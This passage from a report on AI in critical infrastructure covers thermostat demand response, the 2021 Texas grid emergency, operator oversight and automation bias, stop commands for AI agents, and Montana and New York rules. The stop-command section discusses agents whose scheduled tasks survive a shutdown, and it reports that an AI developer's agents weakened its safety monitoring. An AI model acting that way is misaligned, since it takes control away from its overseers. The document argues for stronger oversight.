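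On its current enrolment page for AC Rewards, which covers Colorado, Xcel Energy promises that customers can "opt out of any event, any time". If that promise has no exceptions, Xcel no longer locks customers' thermostats during events. On a hot day in August 2025, Xcel Energy (2025) asked its Colorado customers to set their thermostats to 78°F or higher, about the temperature it had imposed in 2022.

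The technology still allows energy providers to remove the opt-out. Sensi, a thermostat brand, tells its users that a provider can make an event mandatory. According to Google's 2024 page on Xcel's programme for Nest thermostats, the programme limits each adjustment to 4°F (about 2°C) and lets customers end it by changing the temperature. It also reserves "critical" events for emergencies, but the page does not make clear whether customers can end those too.

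Other programmes limit how often and how long the utility may intervene. Tesla describes one in which Xcel draws on home batteries at most 60 times a year, for three hours each time. The battery stops discharging when it reaches a reserve level or the customer opts out. Arizona's APS adjusts when electric cars charge, and EnergyHub's *APS SmartCharge FAQ* says drivers can interrupt this as often as they like without a penalty. Xcel's 2019 terms, by contrast, let it remove customers who opted out too often.

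Limits on how often a home can be adjusted would matter more if AI chose which homes to adjust. Suppose half the homes override 5% of the time and the other half 40%, and each home saves 1 kW when it doesn't override. Adjusting the first group saves an average of 0.95 kW per home, and adjusting the second saves 0.6 kW. A program that maximised savings would therefore choose the first group every time. Some of those households might be out at work, but others might be ill or not know how to override. A yearly cap on adjustments to each home would stop the program from relying on the same people all summer.

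Medical protection exists mainly for complete power cuts. Denver7's *Xcel Energy offers backup battery rebates and advanced shutoff notices* reports that Xcel gives customers who depend on medical devices 72 hours' notice before it cuts power to prevent wildfires. A policy advocate warned that many people who need the notice won't get it. CU Denver's *When the Power Goes Out, Time Runs Out* estimates that about 1% of Americans use medical equipment that needs electricity. At that rate, 22,000 households would include at least 220 such people. Their equipment keeps running when a thermostat is locked, but a list of people who use medical equipment would miss others whose illness makes heat dangerous.

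### How close the Texas grid came to collapse

The emergency in Texas was far larger. Extreme cold in February 2021 froze power stations and gas wells while demand for heating reached a winter record. ERCOT, which operates the grid for about 90% of the state's demand, could import only a little over 1,200 MW.

The Texas grid normally runs at a frequency of 60 hertz (Hz), meaning the current alternates 60 times a second. If demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency falls. Running too slowly can damage them, so they disconnect if the frequency stays low for too long. Under-frequency load shedding is meant to automatically disconnect customers before that happens. In Texas it cuts 5% of demand at 59.3 Hz, another 10% at 58.9 Hz and a final 10% at 58.5 Hz.

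*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas*, the final report of a joint inquiry by NERC and FERC, describes the early hours of 15 February minute by minute. Operators were ordering power cuts by hand while power stations kept failing.

| Time (a.m.) | Frequency | Event | Total cuts ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 | 59.94 Hz | Operators order the first cut | 1,000 MW |
| 1:45 | 59.82 Hz | Second cut | 2,000 MW |
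| 1:50 | 59.50 Hz | Third cut | 5,000 MW |
| 1:51 | Below 59.4 Hz | Generators' nine-minute timers start | 5,000 MW |
| 1:54 | 59.304 Hz | Lowest point | 5,000 MW |
| 1:55 | 59.31 Hz, then above 59.4 Hz | Fourth cut; the timers stop | 8,500 MW |
| 2:00 | Rising | Fifth cut | 10,500 MW |

The frequency was below 59.4 Hz for four minutes and 23 seconds. After nine minutes below that level, about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected, more than a quarter of what was still running. ERCOT (2021) told Congress that the grid could have blacked out if operators had not cut demand so heavily.

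The automatic protection did very little because its first threshold was 59.3 Hz, while the generators' timers started at 59.4 Hz. Between those frequencies, the timers ran but the automatic system did not have to disconnect anyone. The lowest reading was just above 59.3 Hz, close enough for some relays to cut off 276 MW of demand. If the 17,000 MW of generation had then disconnected, all three automatic stages together would have removed only about 15,400 MW of demand. As in Spain, settings that protected individual generators were poorly matched to the needs of the grid. NERC recommended coordinating the generators' settings with those for automatic disconnection of demand.

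The inquiry concluded that the operators were right to cut demand. The shortage continued, and by that evening they had ordered cuts of 20,000 MW. The cuts lasted almost three days. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power at some point because of these cuts or storm damage to power lines. At least 210 people died in the state during the cold spell, and most of the deaths were linked to the loss of power. Some people froze, and others died of carbon monoxide poisoning.

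### How power cuts reduced the fuel supply

Much of Texas's electricity comes from gas, and producing and processing the gas takes electricity. Utilities had lists of customers to protect from power cuts, such as hospitals and police stations, but most of the gas facilities that investigators surveyed were not on them. ERCOT decides how much to cut, and local utilities decide where. ERCOT had not anticipated that the cuts would reach gas facilities and reduce the fuel for power stations.

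This can make a shortage worse. Suppose operators are short of 10,000 MW, and every 100 MW they cut takes another 10 MW of gas-fired generation off the grid. They would have to cut about 11,100 MW to balance supply and demand.

The size of this effect is unknown. NERC's report attributes 23.5% of the fall in gas production to loss of power in one passage and 21.5% in another. Both figures include outages from power lines that the storm brought down, which nobody could separate from deliberate cuts. Freezing and other weather problems caused 58% of the fall. Of the gas-fired units that had trouble getting fuel, 60% had already failed or reduced their output before the first deliberate cut, so the cuts made the fuel shortage worse but did not start it. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) likewise finds that the cuts "partially contributed" to the decline.

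Two administrative mistakes had made the problem more likely. An application form for protected status excluded "field services", a category that usually includes gas producers. The state regulator suggested that this may have discouraged producers from registering. At least one producer had also enrolled some of its sites in ERCOT's demand response programme, which paid it to let ERCOT switch them off in an emergency. The producer had agreed to this, but other people would bear the consequences of losing its gas.

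An optimiser could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a program has to cut 9 MW while disconnecting as few customers as possible. It can cut off a suburb of 3,000 homes or a single gas plant that uses 9 MW. It would choose the gas plant, even if that plant supplied fuel for a 300 MW power station, unless someone had listed the plant as critical or included the gas supply in the program's model.

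### The rules on critical loads since 2021

Texas passed a law in June 2021 that required its regulators to decide which gas facilities count as critical. T&D World's *Texas Commission Adopts Rules for Coordination Between Gas and Electric Industry* (2021) reports that the utility regulator adopted its rule that December. Texas Administrative Code's *Reliability and Continuity of Service* now requires operators of critical gas facilities to send their details to their utility, which has ten business days to confirm that the details are complete. Utilities must give these facilities priority in an emergency. The code also classes hospitals, water works and homes with life-sustaining equipment as critical.

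Being on the list does not guarantee power, because utilities may choose among critical customers when they can't supply them all. The list is therefore closer to a soft constraint than a hard one. The regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, ranks gas facilities in three tiers in its *Guidance Document for Power Delivery and Restoration During Energy Emergencies*. Pipelines that feed power stations are in the first tier and the smallest wells are in the third, but the ranking is not mandatory. The Railroad Commission of Texas (2021), which regulates the state's gas industry, noted that industry groups disagreed about which facilities belonged in the first tier.

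National rules followed more slowly. In February 2024 FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-4 and TOP-002-5* approved a NERC standard that requires transmission operators to identify and prioritise critical gas facilities. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-4 and TOP-002-5* (2024), NERC proposed that it take effect at the start of the first quarter at least six months after approval, which would be 1 October 2024. Texas RE's *Extreme Weather Reliability and Compliance* says the standard is meant to keep critical gas facilities out of demand response and emergency cuts during extreme cold.

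### Why a longer list makes rotation harder

Utilities normally rotate emergency cuts so that each district loses power only briefly. This rotation largely broke down in Texas. FERC reports that the cuts on 15 and 16 February equalled 14–28% of ERCOT's peak demand, while utilities had to reserve circuits carrying another 25% for automatic shedding. They also had to spare critical customers, so the rest of the state had to absorb all the cuts.

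If the cuts rotate evenly, the share of time that an unprotected district spends without power is

C / (1 − A − P)

where C is the share of demand that operators must cut, A is the share reserved for automatic shedding, and P is the share on protected circuits. The table uses the Texas figures for C and A, with invented values for P.

| Protected share (P) | Time without power, 14% cut | Time without power, 28% cut |
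|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 43% |
| 25% | 28% | 56% |
| 40% | 40% | 80% |
| 47% | 50% | 100% |

With 47% of demand protected and a 28% cut, every unprotected district stays dark for the whole emergency. A rule that no district may lose power for more than four hours at a time would then be impossible to meet, like the minimum water pressure after a burst main. Utilities in Texas gained some flexibility by cutting circuits reserved for automatic shedding, but this left less protection against a sudden fall in frequency. NERC accepts this only as a last resort, and says utilities should start with the circuits that disconnect at the lowest frequency, because these are the least likely to be needed for automatic shedding.

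Each addition to the list therefore lengthens the cuts for everyone else. Gas facilities are a partial exception, since keeping them running may reduce the total cut. A utility that can only switch off whole circuits must also spare the streets around a hospital to keep the hospital running. NERC recommends considering remote-controlled switches that disconnect smaller sections, which would let utilities protect critical customers more precisely. If these switches reduced the protected share from 40% to 25%, the time without power in the worst case would fall from 80% to 56%.

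### Whether customers should be able to refuse

Thermostat programmes can help avoid such cuts, which is the main argument for locking the thermostats in an emergency. Suppose a utility is 20 MW short and has 20,000 enrolled homes that can each save 1 kW. If nobody overrides, the programme covers the shortage. If 30% override, the utility is still 6 MW short and has to disconnect a district of 2,000 homes that use 3 kW each. The 6,000 households that overrode stay cooler, but the 2,000 disconnected households lose their air conditioning, lights, fridges and medical equipment without having been paid or asked for their consent.

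On the other side, customers know things about their homes that the utility doesn't, such as whether a sick baby is in the bedroom. An override lets them act on this without proving it to anyone. A lock can also damage the programme. If 30% of the 20,000 households left in anger, the utility would be 6 MW short in every later emergency, not just one. The Colorado participants were only 1.5% of Xcel's customers there, so it is reasonable to ask why these few volunteers should lose control while everyone else kept it.

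A utility can let customers override cuts and enrol extra homes to make up the shortfall. To get 20 MW when 30% of homes override, it needs about 28,600 homes instead of 20,000. At Xcel's rates, the extra 8,600 would cost about $860,000 in sign-up payments and $215,000 a year, not counting equipment. But people are likely to override more often on the hottest days, and if half of them did, the utility would need 40,000 homes.

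In Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019), South Dakota's utility regulator asked why customers should receive a rebate if they could opt out. Xcel replied that it tracked opt-outs and could remove customers who abused them. It could instead have offered to pay more to customers who accepted a thermostat lock in emergencies than to those who wanted to stay free to override. Customers would then have to choose explicitly, and fewer would learn about the lock from a message on the thermostat.

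Customers who accept a lock still need to be able to override it when their home becomes dangerous. The thermostat could unlock above a fixed indoor temperature, or when the customer reports a medical need. If 3% of the 20,000 homes used this exemption, the utility would lose 0.6 MW of demand reduction and could make it up by enrolling about 620 more homes.

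## Control rooms: what human oversight can and cannot do

The Texas operators who cut demand by hand in 2021 had only minutes, but they recognised the danger and acted in time. Guidance published on 3 December 2025 is meant to keep operators able to do the same when control rooms use AI. CISA and its Australian counterpart wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

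### What the nine agencies ask for

The guidance asks the owners and operators of critical infrastructure to:

- limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop
- set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the AI's performance or safety falls below a chosen level
- include ways to bypass or replace the AI in their safety and emergency procedures
- send data out to the AI, so that it has no persistent access to the plant's network.

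All of this is voluntary. The guidance doesn't specifically ask operators to test the bypass, although they can hardly rely on one they have never used.

Its firmest wording is about large language models (LLMs). Because these models can fabricate plausible but false information, CISA writes that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". This doesn't rule out using them for other tasks in a utility. CISA's wording also leaves unclear which other kinds of AI it covers and what counts as a safety decision. K-water's dosing system, for example, is not a language model, but a wrong dose could make water unsafe to drink.

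The agencies say that people are ultimately responsible for safety. They also warn that when an AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before the operators know about it. An operator could therefore be responsible for an event she had no chance to prevent.

### How long an operator has to decide

Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, use the term "last time to decide" for the latest moment at which an action can still work:

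last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

Suppose a line is overloaded and will disconnect automatically in 15 minutes. A power station could relieve it but needs 8 minutes to change its output, so the operator must decide within 7. If the AI takes 1 minute to recommend the change and the operator takes 4 to check it, 2 minutes remain. If two lines overload at once and the same operator checks both recommendations in turn, the second check ends after 9 minutes, which is too late.

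The time available varies enormously between tasks.

| Task | Time available | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a short circuit | Milliseconds (under 70 in the Virginia event of 2024) | Choose the protection settings beforehand |
| Correcting the grid's frequency | Seconds | Set limits beforehand and watch |
| Relieving an overloaded line | Minutes | Approve an action, if few are needed at once |
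| Rescheduling trains after an accident | Minutes | Approve or choose a plan |
| Planning how to reconnect parts of a grid | About half an hour or more | Compare several plans |
| Reviewing California's outage requests for the next day | Hours | Examine the evidence for each |

Operators can therefore realistically approve each action in dispatch and planning, but not in protection or frequency control. During the collapse in Spain, only eight seconds passed between the disconnection of the solar plants near Badajoz and the loss of the last link to France. A rule that required human approval for every automatic action would have made the grid less safe.

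Operators have limited time even for planning. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) reports that German grid operators typically take about 45 minutes to work out by hand how to reconnect parts of the grid, and that Belgian operators aim for under 30. A program can search far more arrangements in that time, but the paper's program checks only the grid's steady state. Checking voltage, short circuits and stability as well would take too much computing, so operators have to do any further studies themselves. Approving the program's plan may therefore involve an engineering study, which operators would not have time for if their utility allowed only two minutes for approval.

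The number of proposals also limits human oversight. If a program makes a proposal every five minutes and a proper check takes three, checking takes up 60% of an operator's time. Supervising two such programs would take 120%, so the operator would have to approve some proposals unchecked.

For faster systems, people can supervise the rules instead of individual actions. Mussi and colleagues describe a highly automated form of train rescheduling in which the program detects problems, decides and acts. Supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains get priority and how long a delay must be before the program responds. Their adjustments can influence later decisions but not the one the program is making now.

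German railways are still at the approval stage. DB InfraGO, which runs the country's main network, already had software that detected conflicts between trains, but dispatchers resolved them from experience. Zieger and Richta (2025), who work there, describe a pilot of an assistant that recommends solutions, mainly for stressful periods with many conflicts. According to Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers*, the dispatcher accepts or rejects each recommendation and then telephones the signalling staff. The company wants to replace many of these calls with a digital process by the end of 2027. This would save dispatchers time when they are busiest, but a call also gives a second person a chance to question the decision.

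### Why a reliable system is hard to supervise

Having enough time doesn't guarantee that a person will notice a problem or know what to do about it. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge saw several problems with this:

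- People lose manual skills that they seldom use, so an operator who used to be an expert may be out of practice when the automation fails.
- The automation tends to fail in unusual conditions, when the operator needs more skill than normal.
- Even motivated people cannot watch a display closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it.
- If designers introduced a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than people, an operator cannot easily check those decisions in real time.

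Bainbridge also pointed out that the first generation of supervisors learned their skills by running the plant manually, and that their successors would not have this experience. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

There is also a good case for automation. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* notes that flying long distances by hand tired pilots dangerously, and that autopilots made flying safer. But the same paper reports that people who use automation cross-check information less often. Still, a utility that refused all automation to preserve its operators' skills would give up a large benefit to avoid a smaller, more manageable risk.

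### The silent alarms of 2003

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 began with an alarm failure in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. The alarm software stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m. Nothing alerted the operators to the fault, and their screens looked normal. A US-Canadian task force investigated the blackout and published its findings in 2004.

Between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m., three major power lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Other companies telephoned to report signs of trouble, but the operators saw nothing on their own system to confirm the reports. They realised at about 3:42 that this system had failed, almost an hour and a half after the alarms stopped. The uncontrolled cascade began shortly after 4:05, and about 50 million people lost power. The task force concluded that cutting roughly 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the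 cascade began could have prevented it.

The problem developed slowly enough for people to handle, but the operators lost most of their time because they took the absence of alarms to mean that all was well. Researchers call this an error of omission, a failure to act because the automation gave no warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as one form of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. The other form is an error of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice.

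A separate device can guard against silent failures. The alarm system sends it a signal every few seconds, and the device sounds its own alarm if the signals stop. Railway track circuits work in much the same way, since a broken wire causes trains to be stopped. An AI that monitors a plant for faults needs this check at least as much as the 2003 software did, because operators may stop looking for faults themselves.

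### How often people follow wrong advice

Medicine provides some of the clearest evidence of errors of commission. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

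| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The figures may not carry over to a power grid, where an operator can often test a suggestion in a simulator. The AI's 30% error rate in the experiment was also unusually high. An AI that made one mistake in a thousand would give its users far more than ten good suggestions before the first bad one, so they might trust it more.

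Explaining an automated system's advice, a common remedy, may not be enough to stop people from following it when it is wrong. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people chose between two manoeuvres with advice from an automated system. They followed correct advice 75.3% of the time and wrong advice 56.6% of the time, so they noticed some of the errors. When the advice was wrong, people who could see more of how the system worked followed it 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but these results give no sign that transparency helped.

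If a program made 1,000 proposals, 10 of them bad, operators who behaved like those participants would approve about 6 of the bad ones and reject about 245 of the good ones. Requiring human approval would remove less than half of the danger and about a quarter of the benefit.

People can make more mistakes by rejecting correct advice than by following wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found this pattern both in 1,592 members of the American public and in cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages appear to count all trials, including those with correct advice, so they are not comparable with the radiologists' results. The difference between the two groups suggests that training, or the kind of person who chooses it, affects how people use advice.

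Many designs call on a person only when the AI is unsure. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe one for power grids, in which the AI warns operators in advance when it has little confidence in its own actions, so that they are not left out until the last moment. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment on 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was only 5.3 points and could have been due to chance. People who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not, even though these were the questions on which the designers needed independent judgement.

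A control room could reduce this effect by asking the operator to diagnose the problem before the AI's recommendation appears. This would take extra time, so it is better suited to planning than to an overload with seven minutes left.

### A test with TenneT's operators

AI4REALNET, a European research project, studies how people and AI can share the control of power grids, railways and air traffic. According to Bessa in *AINETUS*, it has a budget of about €4 million and runs from October 2023 to March 2027. The partners include the grid operators RTE and TenneT. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official report, lists 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, along with programs that simulate cyberattacks and failures. The indicators cover people's trust and workload as well as the AI's reliability.

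One study funded by the project, *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025), tested GridOptions, the tool that offers TenneT's operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines. All eight senior operators who use the tool took part. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room, and three then used the tool freely on broader tasks and rated it.

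| Measure (0 to 100) | Average score | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

Four operators completed every task without help, and none failed a task. The workload and usability scores are weaker evidence, because the researchers had picked two of the three operators for their strong performance in the first part. A workload score of zero also suggests that the session was much calmer than a real emergency. Some of the researchers work for TenneT.

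The study shows that operators can use the tool, but not that they can catch its mistakes, because, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, it included no case in which the AI offered a poor solution. Even if each of the eight operators had seen one bad plan and rejected it, the true rate of missed errors could still have been as high as 31%. To show with 95% confidence that operators miss fewer than 5% of bad plans, a test would need about 59 bad plans and no misses. If one plan in twenty were bad, so that operators didn't come to expect them, the test would need about 1,180 plans in total, or roughly 150 per operator. A utility could spread these over a year of simulator training.

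The tool's design does address over-reliance. Operators first look at which lines will be overloaded, and when, if they do nothing. They add the AI's plans to the screen only after deciding that the grid needs action. They then compare several plans, which requires more thought than clicking "accept". In the recordings, however, operators sometimes skipped the last step, a drawing of the exact switching actions, because they thought they already knew what those would be. They were probably right, but the drawing was their last chance to notice an unexpected switching action in a familiar plan.

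Air traffic control has a more demanding test, although it assesses the AI instead of its supervisor. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the five-month basic course that NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, gives its trainees. An AI agent can practise on about 30 simulated exercises. It then takes three unseen half-hour exercises while an instructor watches and reports on its safety, planning and control. Even if no aircraft came too close to another, a certified assessor who considers the reports together can fail the agent for repeated flaws in technique, which an average score for delay or fuel would miss.

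### What a stop command has to reach

An operator who notices a problem still needs a way to stop the AI. With Google's cooling system, a person could override the AI's commands at any time. That is fairly simple when the program sends one set of settings every five minutes. Newer AI agents can plan a series of tasks, pass some of them to other programs and schedule the rest for later. A stop command must reach all of those tasks too (Water Online, *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, November 2026).

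Suppose an agent at a water utility has twelve tasks waiting for the night. Five are in its own list, four are in a separate scheduling program, and the agent has already loaded three into the controllers at the pumps. If an operator closes the agent, only the five in its own list disappear. The other seven will still run, perhaps hours later, when everyone assumes the AI is off.

A working stop command therefore has to do several things:

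1. **Block new commands.** A gateway outside the agent refuses anything the agent sends to the plant. This is easier if the agent has its own identity on the network, which CISA recommends for its logs.
2. **Cancel waiting tasks everywhere.** These include tasks that the agent has given to other programs, and automatic retries of commands that failed.
3. **Deal with actions already under way.** Some should finish and others should be reversed.
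4. **Start the fallback.** The operator also needs a list of what the agent has done, what the system has cancelled and what remains uncertain.
5. **Confirm the result with the plant's own sensors.** The agent's report that it has stopped is not sufficient evidence.

Commands can also carry an expiry time. For example, the pump controllers can drop any command that the agent has not renewed within ten minutes. This works even when a broken connection keeps the stop command from arriving, but the controllers need a safe setting to return to when a command expires.

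Operators also need the right to switch the AI off. Some control equipment now comes with built-in AI, and CISA advises utilities to agree with suppliers on when they can disable these features and to keep that control themselves. Otherwise, a utility might have to ask the manufacturer to disable them during an emergency.

Limits on an agent reduce the damage it can do before someone stops it. *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* (Tsipursky, 2026) argues that network operators should cap what an agent can do before a person signs off. The cap has to apply to the total change, not just to each command. If an agent may reduce a flow by 5% without approval, ten such reductions would cut it by about 40%.

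The gateway, the cap and the protection layer must be kept where the agent cannot change them. A pressure switch wired directly to a standby pump meets this condition, but a limit stored in a file the agent can edit does not. According to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its AI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, which is a good reason to keep a plant's protection layer out of the AI's reach.

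### The state the plant is left in

A stop command can be dangerous if it interrupts a job halfway. Suppose an agent takes a pipe out of service by closing the main valve and then opening a bypass that carries water around the closed section. If an operator stops the agent between those two steps, the district loses its supply. If the agent opens the bypass first, the operator can stop it at any point and water will still flow.

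Air traffic controllers learn to work in this second way. Aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Carvell and colleagues explain that trainees learn to give instructions that maintain this separation even if no further instructions follow. A controller who loses radio contact then has some time before anything goes wrong. An operator could require the same of an AI agent by allowing only sequences in which every intermediate state is safe. Where that is impossible, the sequence needs marked points at which it may stop, and a stop command should take the plant to the nearest one.

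Whether a stop command is safe also depends on what happens in the hours after it. Suppose an AI lets a water tank run low in the evening because it plans to refill the tank with cheap electricity at 10 p.m. An operator stops it at 9:30, when the water is 2.2 metres deep and falling by 0.4 metres an hour. Firefighters need a reserve of 1.5 metres. If the stop command freezes the pumps as they are, the tank will fall below that reserve at 11:15, even though nothing looks wrong at 9:30. If the command hands control to the old rule, which starts the second pump when the water is below three metres, the pump starts at once.

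The old rule might still fail if the AI had run the tank down to 1.6 metres during a heatwave, because one extra pump might not refill it fast enough. While the AI is in control, it must therefore also be limited, as a train is under ETCS, to putting the plant in states from which the fallback can keep it safe. If the fallback is manual, the limit must also allow for how long people take to understand the situation and how many valves a crew can reach in an hour.

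### Keeping people able to take over

A manual fallback depends on the skill of the people who carry it out. CISA lists the loss of manual skills among the risks of relying on AI, and recommends teaching staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage readings or their own senses. In the AI4REALNET poster *Up-skilling human expertise with AI*, Zinsli, Hamouche and Wäfler compare expertise to a muscle that weakens without exercise.

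Real failures give crews very little practice at taking over. If an AI fails once every two years and five crews share the shifts, each crew has to take over about once in ten years. Many operators would change jobs before their first real takeover.

A utility can give its crews practice at running the plant manually by switching the AI off on purpose. If each of the five crews did this for one shift a month, the AI would be off for 5 of about 90 shifts, and the utility would lose less than 6% of the AI's savings. During tests of AI cooling in commercial buildings, the old controller ran much more often, every other day.

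A utility will naturally choose calm days for planned shifts, so the crews would practise normal operation but not a burst main at 3 a.m. Simulators can fill this gap, as they do for pilots, provided the exercises include failures the AI doesn't report. FirstEnergy's operators needed that kind of practice in 2003, when the fault was in their alarm system.

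## What the law requires in Montana, New York and the European Union

In 2025 Montana's legislature considered requiring operators of critical infrastructure to keep a working stop command for AI and to practise running their plants without it, but it passed a much weaker rule. New York has ordered its utilities to report which AI they use, and the European Union will require human oversight of some infrastructure AI from December 2027. None of these laws sets operating limits for an optimiser, such as a minimum water pressure.

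### The shutdown duty that Montana removed

Montana's Right to Compute Act mainly limits how far state and local government may restrict private computing. The bill that Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), also required anyone who let an AI control a critical facility to be able to switch the AI off. The version that the Legislature passed has no such duty. The governor signed it on 16 April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025).

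| | Original bill | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any machine-learning system that controls a critical facility, in whole or in part | Only "critical" AI, which makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one |
| Switching off | The operator must be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time" | No duty |
| Effects of a shutdown | The operator must consider the disruption that a full shutdown may cause | No duty |
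| Running without the AI | The operator needs a fallback and a plan to continue operations | No duty |
| Risk management policy | The operator must put one into practice, test it and review it every year | The operator must write a reasonable one after deploying the AI, taking account of a recognised framework |
| Federal plans | Not mentioned | A plan made under federal requirements is enough |

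The final act sets no deadline for the policy, so an operator could let an AI control its pumps for months before finishing one. The operator doesn't have to test the policy, review it or show it to anyone. The clause on federal plans does not require the plan to mention AI, so on a literal reading an electricity company could rely on a plan that doesn't cover AI at all. But neither version of the act names an inspector or a penalty, so the shutdown duty might have been hard to enforce too.

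The final act is also unclear about which AI it covers. MultiState notes that Montana law lists 22 categories of critical facility, including power plants and water systems, but that the act doesn't define "consequential decision". In the ordinary sense, the phrase would include a pumping schedule that leaves a hill without water. In Colorado's 2024 AI law, however, it means decisions about matters such as a person's job, loan or housing. If a Montana court adopted that meaning, the act would cover hardly any AI that runs pumps or power lines.

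The act also excludes programs that give information or recommendations in natural language, if an acceptable use policy forbids unlawful content. This exclusion would probably apply to a chatbot that advises control room staff, although CISA's firmest warning is about language models.

### The arguments for and against the duty

Both versions open with technology leaders' warning that some uses of powerful computing could pose a high risk to public health and safety, and with the opposing argument that far-reaching restrictions could infringe rights to property and free expression. Zolnikov told Pluribus News that most states were "going in the wrong direction because of fear-mongering" and that the result was unfair to business. His argument is against AI rules in general, and MultiState does not report why the legislature dropped this duty.

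A reasonable practical objection to the original wording is that "human control" is the wrong fallback for tasks too fast for people, such as correcting a grid's frequency. A manual fallback also costs money, because the operator needs trained staff and working equipment that it may seldom use.

But an operator can't improvise a way to disconnect an AI during an emergency, and the customers who would lose water or power have no say in whether the operator prepares one. The legislature could have answered the objection by allowing an automatic fallback where people are too slow. The original bill allowed some flexibility, since it set only a "reasonable" time limit and required operators to consider the disruption.

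Removing the duty may also make it harder for other public bodies in Montana to impose one. Under the act, a government restriction on lawful private computing that infringes those rights must be necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. MultiState calls this the strictest test that courts apply to laws. The original bill listed the ability to shut down infrastructure AI as an example of such an interest, but the final act lists writing a risk management policy instead. The list is not exhaustive, so a county could still argue that its waterworks need a shutdown rule, but it could not cite an example from the act.

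No other state had copied either version by April 2025. Arizona had just passed a computing law, but it only stops local governments from restricting the computing power people use at home. New Hampshire was considering a constitutional amendment on the right to compute, which MultiState called the only other explicit proposal of its kind.

### The NIST framework behind Montana's act

The Montana Code Annotated section *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) names two frameworks that an operator may use. One is "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The other is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023.

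NIST's framework recommends that organisations have a way to override or deactivate an AI whose results depart from its intended use, and decide who is responsible for using it. A Montana operator following this advice would have something close to the shutdown capability that the legislature removed. But the act only requires operators to consider the framework. The framework also applies to every kind of AI, so it can't specify how quickly a pump must return to its old controller or how much water must be in the tank when it does.

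NIST began work on more specific guidance in April 2026, with a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The note comes before a draft and describes what the profile is meant to cover, so it gives operators little to put into practice. The profile would adapt NIST's voluntary framework to critical infrastructure and would normally be voluntary too. It could still carry some legal weight in Montana, where a court might ask whether an operator that ignored it had written a reasonable policy.

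### What New York's utilities must report

New York began by auditing its utilities' use of AI. The state's Public Service Commission, which regulates them, noted that the extent of AI in their operations "remains unclear" (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). It was concerned about fabricated outputs, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and AI that fails in unfamiliar conditions.

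The commission issued its order on 17 September 2026. According to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* (2026), it applies to 12 named electricity, gas and water utilities, including Con Edison and National Grid. Each had to make two filings by 16 November unless it received an extension:

- **An inventory.** This covers every use of AI in the utility's operations, with a description of the system, its objective and the level of human oversight.
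- **The rules that govern those uses.** These include how the utility verifies the AI's output and tests a system before deployment, what its human overseers do, how they can override the AI, and how the utility protects private data.

Utilities must also state what kind of model they use, such as conventional machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

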